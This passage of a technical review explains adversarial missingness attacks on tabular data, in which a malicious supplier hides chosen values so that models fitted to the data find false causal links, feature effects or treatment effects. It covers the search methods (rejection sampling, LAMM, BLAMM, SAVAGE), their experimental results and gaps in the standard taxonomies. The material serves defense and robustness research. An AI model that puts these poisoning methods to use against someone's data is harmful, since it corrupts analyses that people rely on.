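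These applicants respond to a finished model, whereas a malicious data supplier changes the model itself. A truthful admission rule would not prevent harm from gaps planted in the records the college used to learn it. If the college later retrained its rule on the applications it had received, the new training data would have gaps that depend on the hidden scores. Applicants could then change the model without trying to. Krishnaswamy and colleagues rule this out by assuming that past records are truthful.

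In both settings, deliberate gaps can hide among ordinary ones. Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out that if every past record were complete, the college could reject anyone who left something blank. Similarly, a modeler who never saw innocent gaps could be suspicious of any gaps in a supplier's data.

### Hiding compared with falsifying

In the first hospital table, which has 100 patients, hiding x for 20 patients brought the slope to 0 without changing the averages. A supplier who could write false values would need to change x for only 10 patients. They would change it from 1 to 0 for five who took the drug and recovered, and from 0 to 1 for five who neither took it nor recovered. Each of the four groups would then have 25 patients, with no gaps and the same averages as before. Flipping the outcomes of those ten patients instead would work equally well. Altering takes fewer entries than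 hiding because each altered entry moves a row from one group to another, whereas a hidden entry only removes a row from its group.

An attacker adding realistic false rows would need 20, ten in each of the smaller groups. But if the modeler accepts any number for x, a single false row for a patient with x = 10.6 who did not recover would flatten the line. Checking that x is always 0 or 1 would catch that row, but an omission attack leaves no false values for such a check to find.

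An omitter cannot create evidence that the data do not contain. Suppose all 50 patients who took the drug had recovered. A modeler who drops incomplete rows would then see a 100% recovery rate with the drug, no matter which values the hospital hid. The hospital could make the drug look useless to this modeler by hiding x for everyone who failed to recover without it, but it couldn't make the drug look harmful. Someone who can flip labels or add rows does not have this limit. Imputation can loosen the limit for an omitter too, since a regression imputer may extrapolate and fill a gap with a value that appears nowhere in the table.

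Even when the data contain the evidence a supplier needs, there may be so little of it that the supplier has to hide much of the other data. In one of their 2023 simulations, Koyuncu and colleagues tried only to weaken a causal link from 0.4 to 0.25, and their method emptied two of the six columns in 70% of the rows.

Many defenses against poisoning look for bad rows and discard them. Mohus and colleagues describe one that removes rows that make a classifier less accurate, and others that look for outliers or unusual clusters. After the balanced attack on the hospital table, however, all 80 complete rows are genuine and typical. The modeler could restore the slope of 0.2 by dropping a third of the patients who took the drug without recovering and a third of those who recovered without it, but nothing in the table indicates that those are the rows to drop.

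For this reason, Koyuncu and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that standard defenses such as outlier detection do not apply to omission. The argument is convincing for the table as the supplier delivers it, but once the modeler fills the gaps, the table contains wrong values that a defense might find. In their 2024 preprint, Koyuncu and colleagues tested defenses that discard suspicious rows after imputation, with mixed results.

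The attacks also leave different traces. Mohus and colleagues grade poisoning by the information about the clean data that a very simple detector would need to flag it. At level 0, the attack changes the number of rows. At level 1, it changes how often the values of some feature occur. At level 2, it changes only how often two features occur together, so the detector needs the joint frequencies of every pair of features. Their own attack, at level 2, changes feature values in the training data of generative models so that two features appear together more or less often while each remains as common as before.

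The balanced hospital attack would also reach level 2 if the detector looked only at the recorded values. The version with 17 gaps would be at level 1, because it lowers the share of recorded x values equal to 1 from 50% to 40%. But the scale was not designed for omission, which, unlike altering values, always leaves visible gaps. How suspicious the gaps look depends on how many the modeler expected.

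| Attack | What changes | Access it needs | Traces | Defenses that may miss it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | True labels become false | Write access to labels | Labels that don't fit the row's features | Outlier checks on features alone | Signed labels, or someone relabeling a sample |
| Feature perturbation | True feature values become false | Write access to features | Odd values or changed correlations | Label checks, and checks on one column at a time | Signed values, range checks |
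| Row insertion | False rows join the table | A way to contribute rows | More rows, sometimes with extreme values | Signatures, if the attacker is an approved source | Limits on each contributor, range checks |
| Hiding values | True values disappear | A way to withhold values, and knowledge of what they are | Gaps and their pattern | Signatures, outlier removal, label checks | The evidence already in the data, and how many gaps the modeler accepts |

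An attacker can both create gaps and alter labels or features. A supplier who can alter a few records without much risk could also hide values in others, and so need fewer gaps than by hiding values alone.

### Removing rows and revealing entries

An attacker can also withhold whole rows. Barash and colleagues studied this in *Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* (2020), and Koyuncu and colleagues treat it as an attack on complete-case analysis. If the modeler drops incomplete rows, blanking one entry has the same effect as deleting the row.

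Hiding x and deleting the whole row have different effects when the modeler imputes. If the hospital hides x, the patient's outcome stays in the table, along with any other features that might help to predict x. If the hospital deletes the 20 rows instead, there are no gaps to fill, and the slope is 0 whichever imputation method the modeler prefers. Deletion also gets past signatures that cover a whole record, and the table's missingness rate is zero. The table has fewer rows, but the modeler will notice this only with some idea of how many patients there should have been.

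When this happens by accident, statisticians call it selection bias. Zhu and colleagues model it separately from missing values, with a variable that determines whether a row enters the dataset. In their example, a computer error in a gynecological ward leaves some female patients out of a medical dataset. Even if the remaining rows were complete and correct, the dataset would underrepresent women.

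An attacker can also do the opposite and reveal true values that were missing. Cheng and Ge studied this attack in 2018 for matrix completion, which reconstructs a large table, such as users' ratings of films, from a small share of its entries. According to a summary in Koyuncu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the entries are at first missing in an ignorable way, and the attacker selectively reveals some of them. This breaks the assumptions behind a common family of algorithms and can create false minima, solutions where every small change makes the fit worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

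Adding true data can do harm, and the hospital table shows this in a simpler setting. Suppose x is missing at random for half the patients in each group. The complete rows are 15 patients who took the drug and recovered, 10 who took it and did not recover, 10 who recovered without it and 15 who neither took it nor recovered, so the slope is still 0.2. Now someone reveals the 20 missing values in the two smaller groups. There are 70 complete rows instead of 50, but the recovery rate is 15/35 with the drug and 20/35 without it, so the slope is now −0.14. The extra data bias the estimate here, whereas in Cheng and Ge's problem they can cause the algorithm to get stuck. In both cases, the harm arises because an attacker chose which entries to reveal, and a lower missingness rate does not prevent it.

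### Do the standard taxonomies cover omission?

In the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a data poisoning attacker controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples." The definition does not mention omission. That edition seems to have been current in spring 2026, when *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, described it.

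Adversarial missingness fits the definition if one counts blanking an entry as modifying a sample. Deleting a whole row fits less well, because it neither inserts a sample nor modifies one that the modeler will see. NIST also lists six capabilities that an attacker might have. One of them, "label limit," covers attackers who cannot change the labels of the samples they poison, but the list has no equivalent for attackers who can only withhold data.

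*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide published by Japan's AI Safety Institute, defines data poisoning more narrowly, as intentionally inserting malicious data into a training set. It sorts known attacks into eleven types, none of which is an omission attack, and matches them to categories from NIST and from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry for data poisoning corresponds to five NIST categories, including backdoor, clean-label and targeted poisoning, and none of the five has omission in its name. One of the matching ATLAS categories, "Erode Dataset Integrity," has a name broad enough to include omission.

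The guide recommends protections that follow from its definition: validating the training data, looking for anomalous data points and using training methods that tolerate poisoned inputs. An organization could do all of this without examining why values are missing.

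## How can the most damaging gaps be found?

An attacker with the right access still has to decide which entries to hide. This is easy in the hospital example because the 100 patients fall into only four groups. If the attacker hides only values of x, there are 2^100 possible masks, or about 10^30. But patients in the same group are interchangeable, so only the number hidden in each group matters. That leaves 31 × 21 × 21 × 31 = 423,801 combinations, all of which a computer could try quickly.

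Most tables contain ages, incomes or measurements that make nearly every row different, so this shortcut fails. A table with N rows and d columns has 2^(N×d) possible masks, because each entry can be visible or hidden. For 1,000 rows and ten columns, that number has 3,011 digits. If the modeler drops incomplete rows, the attacker only chooses which rows stay complete, but there are still 2^N choices. Gradient methods, which train most machine-learning models through many small adjustments, don't apply directly, because an entry can't be partly hidden.

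In 2023, Koyuncu and colleagues avoided this search by choosing a missingness mechanism instead of a mask. The attacker can adjust the mechanism's probabilities by small amounts, then draw a mask from them. If the mechanism is a rule based on a row's values, the number of parameters also doesn't grow with the number of rows. However, the attacker can't control exactly which values go missing, since two masks drawn from the same mechanism will differ.

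### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. The attacker starts with a target distribution, which describes the false world that the modeler should believe in. For each kind of row x, the attacker computes the ratio

Λ(x) = p_target(x) / p_true(x)

and keeps the row with probability Λ(x) / Λ_max, where Λ_max is the largest ratio for any kind of row.

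In the hospital table, each group has a share of 0.25 in the target where the drug has no effect. The ratio is 0.25/0.3 = 0.83 for the two larger groups and 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 for the two smaller ones. Dividing both ratios by 1.25 gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1, which are the weights in the balanced attack, so the attacker can calculate them without a search.

The 2023 attack applies this idea to a few chosen columns. To remove arrows pointing to one variable in a causal graph, it masks that variable and its direct causes. A row that fails the random test loses its values in all the masked columns. A row that passes receives a randomly chosen pattern that leaves at least one of those values visible. If the hospital masked both x and y this way, each column would lose about 47% of its values. Koyuncu and colleagues simulated this attack with a version that hides fewer values because rows that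 pass stay complete. This version would hide 20% of each column in the hospital table.

Their main lemma states that if the target distribution preserves the way the unmasked columns depend on the masked ones, then for every pattern of gaps that can occur, the visible values have the distribution they would have under the target. It would follow that a modeler who uses full-information maximum likelihood (FIML) on unlimited data can't find a distribution that fits better than the false target.

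The published proof has an error, however, for rows that lose all their masked columns. These rows failed the test, so they overrepresent whatever the target makes rarer, and their unmasked columns can reveal this. Suppose the hospital table had a third column, z, equal to 1 when x and y match and 0 when they differ. The lemma's condition holds, but every row that loses both x and y has z = 1, whereas under the target only half of them would. The gaps now depend only on z, which is always visible, so they are missing at random (MAR), and FIML would recover the true slope of 0.2.

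The lemma does hold if the target also leaves the distribution of the unmasked columns unchanged. It also holds for the original hospital table, because a row with both x and y masked has no values left. Koyuncu and colleagues also describe a more general version that can mask every column, which avoids the error because failed rows are masked entirely. But with the simplest choice of weights, this version masks nearly half of the table even when the target matches the truth.

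Rejection sampling becomes expensive when Λ_max is large. The attacker can make one kind of row more common only by hiding others, and on average a share 1/Λ_max of the rows pass. If the target makes one kind of row ten times as common, nine-tenths of the rows fail. For k masked columns out of d, Koyuncu and colleagues show that the expected missingness rate of the whole table is at most

(1 − 1/(2Λ_max)) × k/d

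In the simulation, 70% of rows lost both masked columns, which implies a Λ_max of about 3.3. The attack weakened the causal link to 0.25 instead of removing it, both to limit the gaps and because one of the targeted algorithms ignores links weaker than 0.3.

For some common distributions, the ratio has no maximum. One example is two Gaussian columns with a correlation of 0.6 and a target with the same averages and spreads but no correlation. Rows with a very high value in one column and a very low value in the other are much rarer in the true distribution than in the target, and the ratio grows without limit as the values become more extreme. Koyuncu and colleagues instead use the largest ratio among the rows they have. Here, that would typically be about 20 for 1,000 rows, so only 5% of them would stay complete. For 100,000 rows it would be about 280, because a larger table contains more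 extreme rows, so the attack would need a higher missingness rate.

### Simulating the modeler

In rejection sampling, the attacker's choice of target determines the number of gaps. An attacker who wants fewer gaps needs a way to balance their number against the effect on the model. The learned adversarial missingness mechanism (LAMM), from the same 2023 paper, does this when the modeler uses FIML. BLAMM, which Koyuncu and colleagues introduced in 2026, does it when the modeler drops incomplete rows or fills the gaps by mean or regression imputation.

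Both methods solve a problem with two levels. The inner level simulates the modeler's training on data with a given missingness mechanism. The outer level changes the mechanism to make the simulated model more useful to the attacker, while charging a price for each gap. With φ for the mechanism's parameters and θ for the model's, the problem is

minimize over φ: g(θ̃(φ)) + λ × (expected missingness rate of the table)

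where θ̃(φ) is the model that the inner level produces. The function g measures how far that model is from the attacker's goal. It could be the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the ones the attacker wants, or the gap between an estimated treatment effect and a chosen false value. The number λ sets the price of missing data.

A version of this problem for the hospital has only one unknown. Suppose the hospital hides each x in the two larger groups with probability h, and the modeler drops incomplete rows. The inner level gives a slope of

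b(h) = (10 − 30h) / (50 − 30h)

which falls from 0.2 at h = 0 to 0 at h = 1/3. The expected missingness rate of the two-column table is 0.3h. If the hospital wants a slope of 0, the outer level minimizes b(h)² + λ × 0.3h. When gaps are free (λ = 0), the best choice is the balanced attack, with 20 gaps on average. At λ = 0.1, the hospital hides about 18 values and accepts a slope of 0.02. At λ = 0.3, it hides 14 and accepts 0.07. Above λ = 0.64, hiding anything costs more than it gains.

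The formula for b(h) changes smoothly with h, but the result of real training does not. The modeler receives one mask, and a tiny change in h usually leaves it unchanged but occasionally flips an entry, which makes the slope jump. An optimizer given only these results would have no gradient to follow. Both methods therefore replace the modeler's procedure with a smooth stand-in that averages over all the masks the mechanism could produce.

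If the modeler drops incomplete rows, BLAMM's stand-in weights each row's loss by the probability that the row stays complete. If the modeler imputes, the stand-in includes a filled-in copy of each row for every possible pattern of gaps, weighted by the pattern's probability. The attacker's choice of gaps also changes the filled values, so they too must be smooth functions of the missingness mechanism. BLAMM therefore uses the values that the fills approach as the table grows.

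LAMM's stand-in is a modified version of expectation-maximization (EM), the usual algorithm for FIML. EM alternates between using the current parameters to estimate what the missing values contribute and refitting the parameters. The modified version again averages over the possible patterns of gaps. EM can reach different answers from different starting values, and the attacker doesn't know which ones the modeler will use. LAMM therefore trains its mechanism against several random starts at once, and Koyuncu and colleagues used five.

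This simulation predicts the distribution that the modeler will fit but leaves out the search for a causal graph, and the attack depends on the modeler's graph algorithm producing the intended wrong result from that distribution. Koyuncu and colleagues call LAMM a heuristic, and it also has no equivalent of the rejection-sampling lemma.

The published LAMM attacks assume that all columns are jointly Gaussian, which rules out yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient recovered. BLAMM doesn't assume this, but it requires the modeler's loss to be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the parameters cause small, computable changes in the loss. This requirement excludes decision trees but not linear or logistic regression. An attacker can still use BLAMM to design gaps against a simpler model and then try them on a tree-based one, as Koyuncu and colleagues did in 2026.

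BLAMM can represent the mechanism in two ways. One is a small neural network that takes a row's values and returns the probability of each pattern. The other learns separate probabilities for every row. Separate probabilities allow finer control, but only the network could choose gaps for records that arrive later. If the attacker controls only part of the table, BLAMM treats the overall mechanism as a mixture, in which some rows follow the learned probabilities and the rest have no added gaps.

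The amount of computation depends heavily on how many columns the attacker masks. With k masked columns, each row has 2^k possible patterns, so the stand-in for imputation sums N × 2^k terms per loss evaluation. Two columns give four patterns per row, but ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Kovuncu and colleagues point out that even the worst case, N × 2^d terms when all d columns are masked, is far smaller than the original 2^(N×d) masks. It is still impractical for a wide table.

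So far this has not mattered much, because the 2026 experiments never needed to mask more than two columns. The attacks on a feature's importance masked only that feature, and the attack on a treatment effect masked gestational age and the mother's weight gain during pregnancy. But BLAMM doesn't choose the columns. Koyuncu and colleagues describe theirs as "carefully selected," and an attacker with no obvious candidates in a table with many columns would need another way to pick them.

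BLAMM has no stand-in yet for multiple imputation, nearest-neighbour imputation or generative imputation, which Koyuncu and colleagues leave to future work. Nearest-neighbour imputation is difficult to handle because hiding one more value can replace one neighbour with another, making the imputed value jump abruptly. An attacker can still try gaps designed for another method, but BLAMM can't adjust them to the method the modeler uses.

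### Treating the pipeline as a black box

SAVAGE, a stress-testing tool from Zhu and colleagues, runs the real pipeline on each corrupted table and scores the resulting model on separate test data. It therefore needs no smooth approximation of the pipeline, and it can handle nearest-neighbour imputation, decision trees and automated cleaning tools without a formula for how they work.

SAVAGE makes the search manageable by considering only simple rules. A rule for missing values names a target column, a set of conditions and a probability. In one diabetes dataset, for example, SAVAGE selected people with type 2 diabetes whose records showed at most two pregnancies and no family history of the disease. A person can judge whether ordinary data collection could produce a rule like this, which is much harder to do with a neural network's probabilities.

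This search also has an upper level, which chooses the columns that appear in the conditions, and a lower level, which chooses the ranges and the probability. For the upper level, SAVAGE uses beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each stage. It starts with rules that use a single column and tunes each one. If the rule using occupation does the most damage, SAVAGE then tries occupation with age, occupation with gender and so on. It stops when adding another column no longer increases the damage or the rules reach a maximum length.

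The lower level uses Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for choosing settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. After a few random trials, SAVAGE divides the settings into those that did the most damage and the rest. It estimates how common each setting is in the two groups, then tries one that is much more common in the damaging group. Each trial uses a single random draw of the gaps, so the scores are somewhat noisy.

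To save time, SAVAGE also skips rules that are unlikely to do much harm. It considers only rules whose conditions include both the target column and the outcome, consistent with the earlier result that gaps usually have to depend on both to bias a slope. Zhu and colleagues checked this shortcut on an employee dataset by tuning all 5,619 possible combinations of columns. The shortcut kept 1,769 of them, including all 16 of the most harmful but only 128 of the 204 in the next most harmful group.

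They also compared beam search with trying 100 random combinations of columns, using census records and allowing gaps in up to half of the rows. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. With mean imputation, the AUC was 0.80 under the worst rule found by random search and 0.39 under the worst found by beam search. Someone who tried only random combinations could easily conclude that the pipeline was robust.

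Most of SAVAGE's running time goes into rerunning the pipeline. On 30,000 loan applications, the search took just under seven minutes for logistic regression with mean imputation. For DiffPrep, a slower tool that learns how to clean the data, a direct search took over three hours. When Zhu and colleagues chose the columns using a faster pipeline and then tuned the rule on DiffPrep, the search took about 24 minutes. They also searched a 1% sample of a 3.2-million-row version of the dataset in under 20 minutes, compared with an estimated 17.8 hours for the full table. The rules they found on the sample did similar damage on the full data.

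### What each method requires

| Method | What the attacker must know | Main cost | What it cannot yet handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | The true distribution, and that the modeler uses FIML or something similar | Many gaps when the largest ratio is high | A limit on the missingness rate |
| LAMM | The data, and that the modeler uses FIML or something similar | Repeated EM runs, with twice as many patterns for each extra masked column | Non-Gaussian data, such as categories |
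| BLAMM | The data, the type of model and how the modeler handles gaps | Repeated simulated training, with the same doubling when the modeler imputes | Multiple, nearest-neighbour and generative imputation |
| SAVAGE | The data, plus a working copy of the pipeline and test data | One full run of the pipeline for every trial | Gaps in several columns at once, or rules that need more than one set of conditions |

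SAVAGE needs the least theory but possibly the most access, so it suits a modeler testing their own pipeline better than an outside supplier.

The methods also serve different goals. Rejection sampling and LAMM target a specific false distribution, while BLAMM can target coefficients, predictions or treatment effects that the attacker chooses. SAVAGE makes a performance score as bad as possible, so it does not suit an attacker who wants the model to look normal. SAVAGE could in principle use a different score, such as the distance between a coefficient and a false value, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

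None of the methods is guaranteed to find the most damaging gaps. The optimizers in LAMM and BLAMM can settle on a mechanism that no small change improves, even though a very different one would work better. SAVAGE discards most combinations of columns early, and its rules can't express some attacks. In the hospital table, it could find the rule behind the 17-gap attack, which hides x for patients who took the drug and recovered. The balanced attack also hides x for patients who neither took the drug nor recovered, and no single set of ranges selects those two groups without also selecting the other patients. A pipeline could therefore pass SAVAGE's search and still be vulnerable to a more complicated pattern.

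## What have the attacks achieved in experiments?

Researchers have tried these search methods on simulated data and on about a dozen real tables, usually comparing the planted gaps with the same number of random ones. In most tests the planted gaps did far more damage. But the conditions favored the attacker, who saw every true value before choosing what to hide and often knew how the modeler would handle the gaps. Most of the tables have fewer than 50,000 rows, and many of the models are linear or logistic regressions. Researchers also treated the tables as complete before the attack, so the tests don't show what planted gaps do in data that already has ordinary gaps.

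Koyuncu and colleagues derive their random baseline from the attack. If the attack hides a pair of columns in 10% of the rows, the baseline also hides both in 10% of the rows, but it picks those rows without regard to their values.

### Hiding a causal link

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The 2023 experiments used two well-known methods for inferring such a graph. NOTEARS looks for the weighted arrows that best fit the data and discards any arrow with a weight below 0.3. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, then removes a link if a statistical test finds the two variables unrelated after accounting for other variables. Their versions for incomplete tables are MissDAG, which combines NOTEARS with EM, and MissPC.

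Koyuncu and colleagues tested all four methods, filling the gaps with column means for the two that need complete data. MissDAG's output depends on its starting values, so they tried five sets, which made eight setups in total. They counted an attack as successful if the targeted arrow was absent from the modeler's graph.

The smallest test had three variables and 1,000 simulated rows. Variable 1 affected variable 2 with a strength of 0.8 and variable 3 with a strength of 0.9, and the attacker wanted to remove the arrow from 1 to 2 in the graph. LAMM hid 40% of the entries in columns 1 and 2, or 27% of the whole table. This removed the arrow in all eight setups with each of the 50 masks and changed nothing else in the graph, while random gaps never removed the arrow.

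LAMM's success against the PC algorithm is more surprising, because LAMM simulates a modeler who uses FIML, and PC works quite differently. Still, Koyuncu and colleagues describe this experiment as a feasibility check. A modeler might refuse a three-column table in which two columns are missing two-fifths of their values.

The six-variable test used rejection sampling on 50,000 simulated rows. The attack was meant only to weaken a link from 0.4 to 0.25, but it still emptied two columns in 70% of the rows. MissDAG lost the arrow in every attacked run, but random gaps at the same missingness rate often had the same effect. They removed the arrow in every run from one of MissDAG's five starting points, in 85% of runs from another and in 40% from two more. With random gaps, MissDAG reliably kept the arrow only when it started from the true covariances, which a real modeler wouldn't know. So for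 some starting points a modeler might plausibly use, choosing the gaps carefully added little or nothing.

The attack failed against the PC algorithm. MissPC lost the arrow in 5% of runs, and PC after mean imputation never lost it. Koyuncu and colleagues suggest that PC has a lower threshold for keeping a link than NOTEARS does. The sample size supports this explanation. About 15,000 rows stayed complete, which is enough to estimate a link to within roughly 0.01, so a statistical test would easily distinguish 0.25 from zero. The attack relied on the 0.3 cutoff in NOTEARS, which PC does not have.

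After mean imputation, NOTEARS lost the arrow in 60% of runs under attack and in none with random gaps. In both cases, however, its graph differed from the true one by an average of five edges, which is as many as the true graph has. With so much of two columns filled by a constant, the graph was of little use even without an attacker.

The third test used the Sachs dataset, which contains real measurements of 11 signaling molecules in human cells. It has only 853 rows, and causal methods perform poorly on it even when no data are missing. The graph that NOTEARS infers from the complete data differs from the accepted one by 12 edges. Koyuncu and colleagues therefore used the NOTEARS graph as their reference and tried to remove one of its correct edges, from plc to pip2. They set no penalty for missing entries, and LAMM hid about half the entries in three columns, or 13.9% of the table.

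Under attack, MissDAG lost the arrow in 70% to 95% of runs, depending on the starting point, compared with 15% to 50% with random gaps. The smallest difference, 14 runs out of 20 against 10 out of 20, could easily be chance. After mean imputation, NOTEARS and PC both lost the arrow in every run under attack. With random gaps, NOTEARS lost it in 45% of runs and PC in 65%.

MissPC omitted the arrow every time, with either kind of missing data. Koyuncu and colleagues take this as a sign that PC does not produce the NOTEARS graph even without an attack. If MissPC would have omitted the arrow without the attack, its absence under attack is not evidence that the attack worked.

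On these data, the planted gaps also left the rest of the graph more intact than random gaps did. MissDAG's graph differed from the reference by about three or four edges under attack, including the target, and by about five to seven with random gaps.

### Making a feature look irrelevant

An attacker may instead want the modeler to conclude that a feature has no effect. In 2026, Koyuncu and colleagues tested this on four public datasets, using linear regression for California house prices and diabetes progression, and logistic regression for wine quality and German credit risk. In each dataset, they hid values of only one feature, which was highly significant before the attack. They counted an attack as successful if the feature's average p-value over 20 masks was above 0.05.

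The table gives the results for attacks designed for the method the modeler used, with figures from the 2024 preprint by Koyuncu and colleagues.

| Dataset and feature | How the modeler handles gaps | Missingness rate of that column | Average p-value, planted gaps | Average p-value, random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, median income | Mean imputation | 18.1% | 0.79 | about 0 |
| | Dropping rows | 40.2% | 0.10 | about 0 |
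| | Regression imputation | 41.1% | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Wine quality, alcohol | Mean imputation | 5.5% | 0.81 | about 0 |
| | Dropping rows | 14.9% | 0.64 | about 0 |
| | Regression imputation | 15.3% | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Credit risk, installment rate | Mean imputation | 4.5% | 0.87 | 0.0006 |
| | Dropping rows | 9.2% | 0.79 | 0.0006 |
| | Regression imputation | 9.0% | 0.81 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes progression, sex | Dropping rows | 12.5% | 0.83 | 0.004 |

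All ten attacks succeeded, and random gaps never did. The comparison with random gaps matters because losing data raises p-values by itself. In the diabetes data, random gaps raised the p-value from 0.0005 to 0.004, still far below 0.05.

Some of these successes are more impressive than others. With complete data, the installment rate has a coefficient of 0.32 and a p-value of 0.0004. If the gaps leave its standard error roughly unchanged, the attacker only has to lower the coefficient by about 45% to push the p-value past 0.05. Alcohol content has a coefficient of 0.9 and a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁴³, so under the same assumption the attacker has to lower the coefficient by about 86%. The attack did this by hiding 5.5% of the column when the modeler used mean imputation.

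The criterion also uses an average p-value. In the house-price data, the average over 20 masks was 0.099 after dropping incomplete rows, low enough that income may have remained significant under some of the masks.

The coefficients are stronger evidence than the p-values. The attacker's target for the house-price model was the best-fitting model without income. Under mean imputation, the differences between the poisoned model's coefficients and the target's added up to about 1% of the size of the target's coefficients.

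The other coefficients therefore changed too. The coefficient for the average number of rooms went from −0.12 to 0.35, and the one for bedrooms went from 0.78 to −1.42. The modeler had the true median income for 82% of the districts, yet ended up with almost the same model they would have built without the income column. This made the predictions less accurate, because income is the most useful feature in the dataset, and an audit might notice the larger errors.

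The published paper describes the attacks as needing modest missingness rates, below 20%, which is true of eight of the ten cases. In the other two, the attack hid about 40% of the incomes. Those were less than 5% of all the values in the table, but a modeler who dropped incomplete rows would have lost about 40% of the rows, and few modelers would overlook that.

In the earlier two-feature example, hiding 8.4% of one feature's values made that feature look irrelevant but barely reduced accuracy, so the feature had evidently added little to the predictions before the attack. A highly significant feature can contribute little to accuracy, and such features are good targets for an attacker who wants the model's predictions to look normal.

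### Reversing a treatment effect

The most ambitious of the 2026 experiments tried to change a causal estimate from slightly negative to strongly positive. The data cover 11,400 pairs of twins, each weighing less than 2 kg at birth. Koyuncu and colleagues define the treatment as being the heavier twin and the outcome as death in infancy. Of the heavier twins, 16.08% died, compared with 17.69% of the lighter ones, so the true average treatment effect (ATE) is −1.61 percentage points. The researchers randomly kept one twin from each pair, treated the other as unobserved, and used half of the resulting rows for training.

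The attacker wanted the modeler to find an effect of +10 points, which would suggest that heavier babies are much more likely to die. The attacker could not hide the treatment and hid only two background variables, gestational age and the mother's weight gain.

Four estimators were then used to estimate the treatment effect after mean imputation. The linear estimator uses one regression with the treatment as an extra input. T-Net trains a separate neural network for each treatment group, while TARNet's two networks share their first layers. A causal forest averages many decision trees. BLAMM optimized the gaps to attack a logistic regression, so these tests also show whether the attack works on other types of model.

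The table shows the average estimates over five runs, in percentage points, for four levels of control over the rows. Results with random gaps are in parentheses.

| Estimator | 100% of rows | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.9 (−1.5) | 10.1 (−1.6) | 6.3 (−1.7) | 2.3 (−1.3) |
| TARNet | 10.5 (−1.0) | 8.5 (−0.4) | 7.3 (0.0) | 1.6 (−0.4) |
| T-Net | 10.4 (−2.6) | 7.4 (−1.7) | 3.7 (−4.7) | −1.5 (−4.0) |
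| Causal forest | 7.7 (−1.4) | 3.3 (−1.5) | 3.0 (−1.3) | 1.5 (−1.3) |
| Missingness rate of the two columns | 7.2% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

With full control, the attacker hid only 7.2% of the values in the two columns and brought the estimates from three of the four estimators close to the target. The causal forest's estimate was harder to shift, but it still had the wrong sign.

The results at 25% control are weaker. T-Net's estimate of −1.5 almost exactly matches the true effect, but this seems to be a coincidence. Its estimate with random gaps was already wrong at −4.0, and the planted gaps moved it up by about 2.5 points. TARNet's estimate turned positive, but its estimates with planted and random gaps both varied by about two points between runs, and five runs can't establish a difference of that size. The linear estimator and the causal forest varied much less, so their sign reversals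 are convincing.

An attacker who controls fewer rows also has to hide more values in each one. At 25% control, the two columns had a missingness rate of 12.5%, so half of the attacker's own entries in them were missing, while the other suppliers' rows had no gaps.

Koyuncu and colleagues also tried gaps that depended on the hidden variable's own value (MNAR) but were not designed to cause harm. The estimates stayed near −1.61, so MNAR gaps alone are not enough to reverse this effect. This fits the earlier result that harmful gaps usually depend on the outcome too.

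How hiding gestational age can reverse the effect is easiest to see for ordinary linear regression. If the treatment is one of the inputs, its coefficient is

(Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − Σ bₖ × (X̄ₖ₁ − X̄ₖ₀)

Here Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the death rates of the heavier and lighter twins, X̄ₖ₁ and X̄ₖ₀ are the two groups' averages for background variable k after imputation, and bₖ is that variable's coefficient. The sum adjusts for background differences between the groups.

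Suppose the attacker hides gestational age for heavier twins born very early and for lighter twins born relatively late. Mean imputation gives all of them an average gestational age, so the heavier twins now appear to have been born later than the lighter ones. Later birth lowers the risk of death, so the regression adjusts for an advantage the heavier twins did not have. If each extra week lowered mortality by 4 points and imputation created a false difference of one week, the estimate would go from −1.6 to +2.4.

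The attack can't change the first part of the formula, because the treatment and outcome columns are complete. Koyuncu and colleagues chose one twin from each pair at random, so the plain difference in death rates is a fair estimate of the effect, with a standard error of about one point in the training data. A modeler who calculated it would get roughly −1.6 and have good reason to distrust an adjusted estimate of +10. In most observational data, comparing the two estimates is less informative, because the treated and untreated groups differ and the adjustment is supposed to change the estimate.

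### Lowering accuracy

Zhu and colleagues give SAVAGE, their stress-testing tool, a budget, which is the share of training rows that may contain a missing value.

Their clearest comparison uses 905 records from a diabetes study in India and hand-made missingness patterns from Shades-of-Null, an earlier benchmark. With clean data, the model's F1 score was 0.95. With a 10% budget, F1 fell to 0.88 under the hand-made patterns and to 0.81 under the rule that SAVAGE found. With a 30% budget, F1 was 0.87 under the hand-made patterns and 0.36 under SAVAGE's rule. A model that found only 22% of the diabetic patients and raised no false alarms would also score 0.36. Zhu and colleagues checked all five of the benchmark's patterns, and none gave an F1 below 0.86.

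The main difference is that SAVAGE's rule hides values only for people who have type 2 diabetes, whereas the designers of the hand-made patterns considered how features were correlated and which were important. The test data in this experiment also had gaps, but these were random, so the model could learn a link between missing values and diabetes that did not hold for the people it was tested on.

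Zhu and colleagues consider it realistic for gaps to depend on the label. This is plausible when someone compiles the records after the diagnosis, but less so when a clinic records the features before the diagnosis. A malicious supplier who can see the diagnoses could create such gaps in either case.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked logistic regression on other datasets, which covered census incomes, employee resignations, credit card defaults and police stops. Gaps in one column, in less than 10% of the rows, lowered the AUC by more than 0.05 under most data-cleaning methods they tried. With gaps in 30% of the rows, the drop was usually more than 0.15. The police data were an exception, probably because they have fewer highly predictive features for an attacker to target.

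Decision trees, random forests and small neural networks were also vulnerable on the two datasets where Zhu and colleagues tested them. The random forests were the most robust. The neural networks had a single hidden layer of ten neurons, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

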